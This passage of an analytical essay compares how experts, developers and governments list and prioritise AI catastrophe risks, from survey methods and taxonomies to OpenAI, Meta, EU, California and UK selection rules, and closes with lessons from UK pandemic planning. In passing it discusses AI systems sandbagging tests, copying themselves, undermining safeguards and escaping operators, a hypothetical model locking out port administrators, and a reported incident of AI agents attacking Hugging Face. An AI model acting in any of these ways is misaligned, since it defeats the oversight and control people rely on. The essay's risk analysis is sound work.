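The 24 risks overlap, so adding up their probabilities could count the same catastrophe more than once. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". In MIT Sloan's press release about the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the figures into one overall risk.

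Misjudging how much the risks overlap could cause a large error in the overall estimate. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they were all descriptions of the same event. The survey doesn't show where the true chance falls between these figures, or whether the 10% is right.

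The experts may also have had very different catastrophes in mind. One could have put points in the top level for $100 billion in cybercrime losses, and another for a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these harms may not be equivalent. They add that authoritarian rule that nobody can remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The probabilities may be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. The team replies that its results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but that still allows for a true figure of 2% where the panel said 20%.

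Unlike those of the 2021 survey, the results include no figure for catastrophes outside the list. The 24 risks come from a project that combined 74 earlier classifications containing 1,725 risks, most of which fitted into one of its categories. The project's designers meant the categories to cover every risk without overlapping, but Saeri and colleagues accept that not every catastrophic scenario fits neatly into them.

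### Sorting by cause, pathway or outcome

Competitive dynamics is an odd entry in a ranking of catastrophes because a race between AI developers does most of its damage by causing something else, such as the release of an unsafe model. Ranking it against cyberattacks makes little sense, since a race can lead to them.

Published lists mix causes and outcomes in much the same way. Chin reviewed many of them and found the choice of categories "fairly subjective". One of these lists, a 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues, has four categories. The table compares it with later lists and with the two surveys.

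| List | Entries | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | Superintelligence, influence-seeking, easy-to-measure goals, war, misuse | Mostly pathway, and actor for war and misuse |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks, rogue AIs | Cause |
| Chin, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; geopolitical risk | A mixture: means of attack, speed of the pathway, and what suffers |
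| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Deviation, Bounded loss of control, Strict loss of control | Outcome, by severity and persistence |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2026 | 24 risks, from discrimination to multi-agent failures | Mostly cause and pathway, with some outcomes |

Suppose a company skips some of its safety tests because a rival is about to release a similar model. A customer uses the new model to run a country's ports, and the model locks out the administrators in order to meet a badly worded target. Engineers regain control after three weeks, at great cost.

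Readers using the 2023 overview could file this case under the AI race, under organisational risks because of the skipped tests, or under rogue AIs. It would be a sudden loss of control on Chin's list, and Stix and colleagues would call it Bounded. In the 2026 survey it could be competitive dynamics or AI misalignment. It has no place in Critch and Tsimerman's tree, which sorts by who meant to kill, because nearly everyone survives. Readers could agree on every fact about the ports and still seem to be worried about half a dozen different things.

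Even after allowing for differences in labelling, the lists disagree somewhat about what to include. Chin gives environmental risk its own entry, while the 2023 overview has no obvious place for it. Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment, although Clarke and colleagues' respondents considered at least one form of it, in which AI pursues easy-to-measure goals, about as likely as a hostile superintelligence.

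### Describing each risk in several ways at once

Chin suggests a way around the choice of a single sorting rule, which is to describe each risk on seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** does someone mean to cause harm?
- **Competency:** does the model succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful?
- **Entity:** does the harm come from people, from AI, or from both?
- **Polarity:** does it involve one AI agent or several interacting ones?
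- **Linearity:** does it follow a simple chain of events, or involve feedback and cascades?
- **Reach:** does the harm stay with those directly involved, or spread to others?
- **Order:** is it a direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier one, such as political unrest after mass unemployment?

Six of these dimensions have two options and one has three, which makes 192 combinations. Six risk types can cover only a few of them. Some combinations won't make sense, but a planner could look through the rest for neglected dangers, much as a HAZOP team works through its guide words. Chin chose three of the six types (CBRN weapons, cyber offence and sudden loss of control) because leading developers already test for them. Chin chose the other three partly because they have distinct combinations of dimensions.

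Assigning the labels still requires judgement. Chin marks the reach of CBRN risks as "internalized", meaning that the harm mostly stays with those directly involved. That may be reasonable if the victims of an attack count as directly involved. Another analyst could choose the opposite label because an engineered virus infects people with no connection to the attacker.

### What "loss of control" means

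Two lists may use the same words to mean different things. Stix and colleagues compared definitions of loss of control and found several disagreements. Some researchers think it requires AI more intelligent than people, while others think a "sufficiently capable machine" is enough. Some definitions concern control, and others only oversight. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where people may be able to regain control. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large international group of experts, covers only cases with no clear path to regaining it.

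Survey answers depend on how people define loss of control. Suppose two experts agree that an AI system has a 10% chance of escaping its operators, and that people would recapture it in nine cases out of ten. An expert who counts any escape as loss of control would put the probability at 10%, while one who counts only escapes where the system is never recaptured would put it at 1%.

Other industries did not offer a usable definition of loss of control. In aviation, the term can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended path, and in cybersecurity it can mean that someone has accessed personal data without permission. Stix and colleagues therefore replaced the single term with their three degrees, and used the US threshold for a national-level event as the upper limit of Deviation.

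The degrees combine severity and persistence, which don't always go together. The team used economic impact to represent both when it plotted its scenarios, so a loss of control that was permanent but did little economic damage would be hard to place. It might look like Deviation at first and turn out much worse over a century.

Planners may find the team's idea of a "state of vulnerability" more useful than the degrees. In this state, AI systems already have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it, such as an AI system's own goals or an ordinary malfunction. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach this state because there are strong incentives to give AI systems more important work and wider permissions. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate a probability.

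Many pathways pass through the state of vulnerability, though it isn't itself an end state. In the ports example, an official could ask whether the AI system needs the power to remove administrators' accounts. Taking that power away would help against both a bad goal and a software fault, so the official wouldn't have to predict which would occur.

### Harms that combine

All of these lists put dangers in separate entries. Bales challenges this with a polycrisis model, in which several harms from AI interact and together become an existential catastrophe. Barak's "hot mess" is a similar idea, but Bales explains the mechanism in more detail.

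The model consists of three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. The second is that these harms will interact, making the total much greater than the sum of what each would do alone. The third is that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe. Bales starts from a fairly familiar world in which no one actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent has unlimited ambitions, so the argument doesn't require a hostile superintelligence at the start.

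Most of the work is done by the second claim, and Bales gives four ways in which one harm could weaken society's response to the others:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- Responding to some harms uses up the people and money needed for the rest, as COVID-19 left little spare capacity in British hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so those with the most power have less reason to act.
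- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

To illustrate the second mechanism, suppose a country's emergency services can handle two cyberattacks at a time. An attack costs $1 billion if they respond and $10 billion if they can't. Four attacks in four different years would cost $4 billion. The same four attacks in one week would cost $22 billion, because the services could respond to only two. A risk register that listed the attacks separately would give the lower figure.

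Harms can also feed back into one another. Disinformation might damage the economy, the resulting unemployment might alienate people, and alienated people might believe more disinformation. If each round adds 50% as much harm as the one before, the total is twice the original harm. At 90%, the total is ten times the original, and at 100% or more it keeps growing until something else stops it. A small error in estimating the strength of the feedback can therefore cause a large error in the estimated total.

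Bales admits that interactions can also help. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI might make governments more effective. Bales sets these possibilities aside to explore how things could go badly wrong. The paper shows that a polycrisis is possible and gives some reasons to take it seriously, but it doesn't show that the harmful interactions would outweigh the helpful ones.

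The best defence of lists, as with the hot mess, is that a planner can list the end states without listing the combinations. Bales himself describes three main routes to catastrophe. In the first, a few people, companies or countries hold extreme power and keep it. In the second, competition pushes everyone to hand decisions to AI systems, until nobody can take them back. In the third, AI systems take over, which would be easier if society had already given them power and lost its ability to respond. A list based on these routes would include lasting concentration of power, permanent loss of human influence and extinction.

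I think this reply answers the claim that polycrises make end states impossible to name, but it doesn't justify the usual way of using a list, in which one team works on each entry and someone adds up the results. If four cyberattacks in a week can do five times as much damage as four in separate years, no team working on single attacks will find the problem. The probabilities of the end states would also depend on how the harms interact, which nobody knows how to measure.

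One improvement would be to plan for the condition that makes the other harms worse. Bales suggests that efforts to reduce the risk might focus on preventing extreme concentration of power and protecting society's ability to deal with problems. A government could start by asking how many serious emergencies its hospitals, engineers and courts could handle at once, and what would happen if there were one more.

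### What agreement is worth

The lists overlap a good deal, and most include some form of misuse and loss of control. But the people who write them read the same papers and sometimes work together. Chin chose risks that were already common in the literature, and Stix and colleagues took their scenarios from earlier publications. The 24 risks in the 2026 survey came from 74 earlier classifications. Chin also co-wrote that survey, and many of its authors served on its panel.

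Shared reading makes a large panel less informative than it looks. Suppose n experts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. Their average is then about as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of 272 experts have a correlation of only 0.1, the panel gives about as much information as ten independent experts. Doubling it to 544 would add almost nothing, because people with the same blind spots can't correct one another. Nobody has measured the real correlation, so the figure of ten is only an illustration.

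The Delphi method probably increases the correlation. Reading other people's reasons can clear up misunderstandings, which is partly why Saeri and colleagues chose the method, but it can also draw people towards the group's answer. The first-round answers would be more useful than the final ones to a planner who wants independent opinions.

Agreement is better evidence that people can name the dangers. If specialists from many countries and professions can rate an entry and give relevant reasons, they probably have roughly the same thing in mind. But experts in the 2026 survey interpreted one of its 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, so differently that the team left it out of the main figures. A planner could test a list of end states by checking whether people who use the same label describe the same outcome.

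Agreement between lists is much weaker evidence that a list is complete. Two hospital teams both failed to list missed antibiotic doses, so their agreement didn't show that either list was complete. Even a large review of published risks can't include a danger that nobody has published. The unpublished scenarios in the 2021 survey show that specialists may know of dangers that such a review would miss.

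The disagreements may be more informative. The researchers in 2020 worked in a small field with a shared literature, yet they gave the same scenarios probabilities ranging from almost nothing to 70% or more. Reading the same work would tend to make their answers more similar, so the evidence they shared must have left a great deal uncertain.

A future survey could learn more about the gaps in the list by asking people to describe their own catastrophes before showing it to them. It should include people who don't read about AI risk for a living, such as grid engineers, nurses and bank supervisors. If they wrote 200 scenarios and 30 fitted no entry, the organisers would have 30 specific gaps to investigate. They would then know more about what the residual category contains, though not how probable it is.

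## Criteria that developers and governments use to choose outcomes

A company that is about to release a model has to decide what to test it for, even while specialists disagree about AI catastrophes. Several developers and governments have published the rules they use to decide. These rules determine where a lot of staff time and money goes, and they leave out some outcomes that specialists take seriously. For example, power centralisation was among the most severe risks in the 2026 survey, but neither OpenAI nor Meta lists it separately.

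### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI starts from capabilities, meaning things a model can do. Under the framework it published in April 2025, it tracks a capability most closely only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
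- **Severe:** a plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost) using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

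Whether a risk counts as net new depends on its wording. States ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, so "an epidemic caused by a biological weapon" does not count, but "an epidemic caused by one person with basic scientific training" probably does.

OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the criteria pick out capabilities it should prepare for in advance. This helps explain the fifth criterion, because a company has less need to build safeguards beforehand if people can notice a harm as it develops and repair it.

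Each tracked capability has two thresholds. For biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do all the engineering without people. High capability requires safeguards before the model's release, while Critical capability requires them during development too. The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and check both the model's advice and its ability to carry out tasks such as ordering materials online.

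AI self-improvement fits the criteria less well because the framework doesn't connect it to a particular catastrophe. OpenAI describes the danger as a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities whose harmful consequences are hard to predict. But it can measure the acceleration. One sign of Critical capability is making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks instead of twenty, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI is therefore willing to monitor a cause without knowing which end state it would lead to.

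### The research tier and what OpenAI left out

A capability that doesn't meet the criteria can go on a second list if it could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI calls these Research Categories and promises to develop threat models and tests for them. There are five:

- carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use, for example by hiding an ability
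- surviving, copying itself and gathering resources
- undermining safeguards
- helping someone make nuclear or radiological weapons

Some of these matter mainly because they affect the first list. A model that was good at sandbagging might not harm anyone directly, but it would make every other test less trustworthy.

OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological weapons on the second list for two reasons. The first is that a chatbot can't supply fissile material, which makes the pathway harder to complete. The second is that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the danger outside a classified setting. This second reason doesn't depend on how likely or severe a nuclear attack would be.

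OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying that it didn't fit the criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still forbids people to use its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wasn't convinced by this argument. He accepts that society has to respond but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. The company's previous framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

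### Has OpenAI changed its criteria?

OpenAI has said it will revise the framework, but the five criteria still appear to be in force. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026 it had early evidence that a model called Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that went beyond it.

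Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and linked to the April 2025 framework for the definition. At the end of November it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes a starting point for safety standards that developers could share. The proposal doesn't replace OpenAI's own selection rule.

The Astra case shows how a measurable threshold can change a developer's behavior. Once OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules. It also paused some training that summer, though it attributes the pause partly to an incident in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

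### Meta starts from outcomes

OpenAI says that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria. The AGORA database of AI policies summarises that February 2025 document in its entry *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*. Meta focuses on potential catastrophic outcomes, then uses threat modelling and tests to decide who may access a model and whether to develop it further.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it calls significantly updated and more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework keeps what Meta calls an "outcomes-led approach" and defines catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control.

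Starting from the outcome can help evaluators decide what to test. In a hypothetical attack to shut down a country's payment system, the attacker has to complete four steps. The chance of success is 90% for each of the first three and 1% for the last, so the whole attack has a 0.7% chance of working. A model that raises the first step from 90% to 99% might look impressive in a test, but the attack would still have only a 0.8% chance. Raising the last step from 1% to 50% would give the attack a 36% chance, so someone who works back from the outcome would know to test whether a model helps with that step.

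The disadvantage of starting from outcomes is that the analyst has to think of them first. Starting from capabilities gives a developer some chance of noticing a dangerous skill before anyone has imagined how it could be used.

### The EU's four risks and its search for others

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how. Regulators presume that developers who follow the code comply with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess:

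- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories also have to look for other risks. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out a procedure:

1. The developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It has to consider incidents, near misses and information from EU officials, and draw on a set of examples that includes the concentration of power.
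2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.
3. It decides which of the risks its own model creates.
4. It writes scenarios for each of them.

Under the EU's procedure, six other features strengthen the case for including a risk. Two of these are that the harm could happen too fast for people to respond and that it would be hard to reverse. OpenAI's fifth criterion requires at least one of two similar features, so a slow, reversible harm could qualify under the EU's procedure but not under OpenAI's.

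For each risk, the developer defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk that the developer found for itself, the developer may use another test, but the code doesn't allow this for the four specified risks.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, while saying that its existing framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new document covers only the EU's four risks. Concentration of power isn't a category, although the code names it as an example. OpenAI may have considered it and decided that its models don't create the risk, but outsiders can't check. CSET criticises the code for requiring developers to publish summaries only in limited circumstances.

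OpenAI removed persuasion from one of its two lists of risks, and a year later added manipulation to the other because the law required it. The law doesn't specify how to measure manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, gives no table of tiers for manipulation, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except for those about self-improvement.

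### California's single incident and the UK's two years

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, has a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's own framework. The law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI's compliance document leaves out serious injuries when it describes this threshold. The harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

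An AI-run attack on hospitals that killed 300 people would meet this threshold but fall far short of the thousands in OpenAI's framework. The words "single incident", though, exclude harm that accumulates. If a model's bad medical advice killed 10,000 people, each in a separate home, no single case would pass 50.

The UK ranks national emergencies in its National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues report that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away or with an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000. They add that the government treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks rather than as an emergency in its own right.

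The time limit probably excludes more AI risks than the probability floor does. For example, a catastrophe might be impossible for the next two years but have a 3% chance of happening in each year after that. It would have about a 22% chance of happening within a decade, yet an assessment with a two-year horizon would leave it out. By the time the assessment included it, the government would have at most two years to prepare.

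A different problem with a probability floor is that someone has to estimate the probability before applying it. The UK partly addresses this by also assessing what the government can do in an emergency, whatever the cause. In 2026 it reviewed 23 such capabilities and had a red team challenge the results for the first time. The rating pilot by Mengesha and colleagues extends this idea to AI.

### What makes an end state tractable

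None of these organisations publishes a test for whether an end state is tractable, meaning that a planner can do something useful about it in advance. The five conditions below are the author's synthesis of their rules.

**People can recognise the end state.** Planners need to agree on what would count as reaching it. This is easy for a bank's insolvency, and almost as easy for AI catastrophes that can be measured in deaths or dollars. It is harder for a loss of human influence, which those measures don't capture.

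**Developers and governments choose outcomes they can trace back to causes.** OpenAI's plausibility criterion and the EU's scenarios both require a causal pathway to the outcome. Without one, a planner doesn't know where to put a safeguard.

**They can measure whether the outcome is getting closer.** Planners need a warning sign that appears before the harm. The EU's requirement to define a tier that the model hasn't reached helps, because developers can then watch for signs that the model is approaching it.

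**They can interrupt it in time.** The warning has to come early enough for people to notice it, decide what to do and act. Under rules OpenAI introduced in August 2026, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The two steps could take an hour, long enough for the hospital's coding agent to make 30 changes.

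**Someone has the job and the power to act.** Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that an unreleased model has copied itself to rented computers today, and asking who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code similarly warned, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development.

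Severity and novelty aren't on this list because they inform other decisions. Severity helps determine whether an outcome deserves the effort, and novelty helps determine whether AI developers should be the ones to make that effort. Irreversibility is a strong reason to prepare for an end state, but it also makes the end state less tractable, since people can act only before it happens.

The table applies the five conditions to four outcomes. The ratings are also the author's own.

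| | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of control | Seizure of power by a few people | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognise** | Yes, though AI's part may stay hidden | Yes if the AI resists openly, no if it hides | Yes for a coup, less so for a slow takeover | Probably only late |
| **Trace** | Well, through known steps | Partly, with many proposed mechanisms | Partly, with past coups as a guide | Partly, through many small causes |
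| **Measure** | Partly, by testing how much models help | Partly, but a model may sandbag | Poorly with capability tests | Poorly, through indirect signs |
| **Interrupt** | At several points before release, fewer after | While people can still cut off the system | While officials and soldiers can refuse | For many years, but nothing forces a decision |
| **Assign** | Health and security agencies, and developers | The developer at first, unclear after an escape | The people in charge may be the plotters | Nobody |

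A pandemic is the most tractable of the four. Health agencies already count cases, and scientists understand the steps of an attack well enough to test models on them. But these tests measure only how much help a model gives, and the chance of an attack also depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out and can get the materials.

Loss of control is harder to measure because the model being tested may interfere with the test. In the top tier of OpenAI's scale, monitoring can no longer reliably show whether a model is evading human control. A developer couldn't trust a reassuring test result at that tier, so it would need to act at a lower one, while its tests still worked.

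Tests of a model's behaviour are a poor measure of the risk that someone will use it to seize power, because a conspirator would want a model that obeys perfectly. Measuring how many people could stop an illegal order would be more useful. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 1,000 soldiers and officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82%. Real conspirators choose people they trust, so the first figure is too low, but a government could still monitor how many people a coup would need. It could also require officials from separate institutions to approve certain commands, and audit whether those officials can refuse.

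### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their future without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Its argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because people have formal powers, such as votes and the freedom to choose what they buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on.

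If AI systems can do all this work, institutions will need people less. A simplified version of the process might go like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and companies that don't do so lose business.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so the government relies more on taxes from AI companies.
3. Officials pay more attention to those companies and less to voters, who can no longer put pressure on anyone by going on strike.
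4. People get most of their news and advice from AI systems, which influence what they ask of politicians.
5. Nobody remembers how to run the hospitals and ministries without AI, so reversing course would be ruinous.

Every step could be legal, and many would make life better at the time. The result could happen without any AI system disobeying or any person planning it.

There is some evidence for the general mechanism. Political scientists have argued that governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens and so answer to them less, though they dispute how strong the effect is. On the other hand, many more people in rich countries gained the vote while machines were replacing most farm labour. But displaced farm workers found other jobs, so employers and governments still needed them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI would leave people with work that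 institutions need and, if it didn't, whether votes and property rights would protect them.

People might also use AI to defend their interests. An assistant that read every bill and explained its effects could make voters more powerful, provided that it worked for them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument shows that aligning individual AI systems with their users might not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because competition can push everyone towards a result that few people want. It doesn't show that disempowerment is inevitable.

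None of the selection rules fits this outcome well. California requires a single incident, which this isn't, and most of it would fall outside the UK's two-year window. It could happen without the deaths or economic losses in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Slowness alone wouldn't exclude it from OpenAI's list, because irreparable harm also meets the fifth criterion. The EU's procedure fits it best, since it covers risks to society as a whole and gives weight to how many people a model reaches. But it concerns risks from one developer's model. If ten companies each supplied a tenth of the AI systems involved, each could honestly report that its own model wouldn't disempower anyone.

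OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* comes closer to addressing the problem by supporting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could help, but people could still hand over most decisions to systems below the limit, so how much they delegate also matters.

The trigger is missing partly because of how planners measure change. Suppose taxes on wages provide 60% of a government's revenue, and that share falls by two percentage points a year. An alarm set for a fall of more than five points in one year would never go off, even though the share would fall to 10% after 25 years. An alarm set for a fall of more than 15 points below a fixed starting year would go off in year eight.

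This figure alone wouldn't prove that people were losing influence, because a government might choose to tax wages less. A second measure could be how easily people could take back control. Each year, an audit office might pick 100 public services at random and ask them to work for a day without AI. If 90 managed it the first year and only 40 five years later, parliament would know that taking back control was getting harder. The test would also make someone responsible for monitoring this outcome, which nobody is now. These measures wouldn't settle what parliament should do, but an outcome that looks intractable may only lack an agreed measure and someone responsible for it.

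### Do the rules favour what is easy to measure?

A serious objection to tractability rules is that they direct effort to dangers that are easy to test for. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, since OpenAI said it moved them to its second list partly because they are hard to study. A company could also forget that it chose its list partly for convenience. As staff built better tests for the three tracked areas each year, the accumulating results would make those areas look even more important.

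Persuasion is a weaker example of a risk excluded because it is hard to test, although critics often mention it. Researchers can test persuasion by letting people talk to a model and checking whether they change their minds. OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed a wider response. If dropping it was a mistake, the problem was measuring severity by deaths and dollars, which a better persuasion test wouldn't fix.

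Defenders of the rules can reply that a threshold works only if the risk is measured. A company could promise to stop if society became "too dependent" on its models, but its managers would decide what that meant, probably just before a profitable release. CSET points out that developers who follow the EU code choose how much risk to accept but have to define their limits beforehand, so they can't easily adjust them when a deadline approaches. Defining limits beforehand helps only if someone can tell whether the model has crossed them.

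Measurement doesn't guarantee this protection either. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A measurable criterion works best when someone other than the developer can repeat the measurement.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation somewhat supports the reply. EU rules put the risk on the list, but OpenAI still had no settled tiers for it almost a year after the code appeared. Adding gradual disempowerment to every developer's list would probably also produce a new heading with little detail under it.

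But the reply only justifies leaving unmeasured dangers off a list of thresholds, not ignoring them. Planners can still ban certain uses, divide authority among several institutions, keep staff who can work without AI, or pay for research into better measures. OpenAI's research tier does some of this, but all five of its entries describe what a model can do or tends to do. None concerns how much a society relies on models, so gradual disempowerment doesn't fit naturally there either.

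Measurability should affect how much money a danger gets, and when. In an invented example, a planner faces a measurable catastrophe with a probability of 2% and an unmeasured one with a probability of 6%. Spending $10 million on the measurable one would halve its probability to 1%, and another $10 million would halve it again to 0.5%. Spending $10 million on research into the unmeasured one has a 20% chance of producing a measure that would let safeguards cut its probability to 3%. If the safeguards cost little, the research would remove an average of 0.6 percentage points of risk. That is less than the first $10 million spent on the measurable catastrophe would remove, but more than the second $10 million would.

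The first $10 million should therefore go to the measurable danger, where it removes one percentage point. The next $10 million should go to the research, because spending it on the measurable danger would remove only half a point. A rule that excluded the unmeasured danger would lead to the wrong decision every time after the first.

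## Earlier lists compared with what later happened

A government or company can choose its list of outcomes carefully and still be unprepared for what happens. Comparing an old list with later events helps show why. The planners may have left out the end state, listed it but missed the pathway that led there, or foreseen both but underestimated the severity. Planners need to know which failure occurred because each needs a different fix.

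No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the best-documented comparisons come from public health and nuclear power.

### The UK's two pandemics on paper

UK officials rated pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his first-day briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, with 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case", meaning a severe but plausible one. A respiratory virus did cause a pandemic, but Hallett (2024), the inquiry's chair, concluded in *Module 1* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

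Officials used only two worst cases to represent all human infectious diseases. The table compares the 2019 versions with Covid-19:

| | Pandemic influenza | Other new disease | Covid-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | Over 225,000 by June 2023 |
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 | About 22 million official cases |
| Assumption about control | No countermeasures included | Basic contact tracing would control it | |

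The list included the end state, if that means a country with hundreds of thousands dead and its hospitals under extreme strain. The severity was within the range officials had considered. Lockdowns and vaccines kept the death toll down, but a rough calculation suggests the toll might have stayed within that range even without them. Hallett gives an infection fatality ratio of 0.67% to 1.18%. If 90% of the UK's 67 million people had caught the virus at those ratios, between about 400,000 and 710,000 would have died. Overwhelmed hospitals could have pushed the number higher.

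Officials had scenarios for an influenza pandemic and for a limited outbreak of another virus, but none for what happened, a pandemic caused by a virus other than influenza.

The figure of 200 deaths came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which killed 774 people worldwide. In 2013 an expert committee told the government that an outbreak on this scale was likely, and that nobody could yet estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department then based its scenario on SARS alone, and so assigned a small number to a residual category whose size the committee had, in effect, said was unknown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls this a significant error.

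Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, told the inquiry that the unit didn't have the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. This is a reasonable concern, since every extra scenario takes staff time. But the missing scenario wasn't hard to imagine. Coronaviruses had caused both SARS and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) within the previous two decades, and the inquiry considers that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable.

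### Was spread without symptoms the surprise?

Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure of the UK's plans on unexpected spread by people without symptoms, but the inquiry's evidence makes this explanation less convincing. Hallett's table of past pandemics marks infection without symptoms as widespread in the influenza pandemics that began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009. Influenza planners should therefore have expected many infected people to feel well. (The table records infections, not how often those people infected others, so it doesn't settle the matter.)

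By contrast, according to the same table, infection without symptoms was not widespread with SARS, which makes it easier to stop an outbreak by finding and isolating sick people. A planner who used SARS as the model for every new disease except influenza would therefore have been too optimistic about contact tracing.

Spread without symptoms made Covid-19 harder to control. Jefferson (2025), in *Transmitting uncertainty*, summarises a later report from the same inquiry as finding that it was widespread and made symptom-based control ineffective. But influenza also spreads without symptoms, so this can't by itself explain why an influenza plan didn't fit Covid-19.

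### A plan to cope with the deaths

The inquiry found that the government's 2011 influenza strategy had no plan for suppressing the virus, a fault that would have mattered even in an influenza pandemic. The government thought that stopping the spread would almost certainly be impossible. The strategy assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, up to 2.5% of those people would die, or up to 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. Local planners were supposed to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

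Hancock told the inquiry that this assumption was a bigger mistake than preparing for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy for a year and a half before the pandemic, so he had a motive to blame a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and England's chief medical officer "half" agreed.

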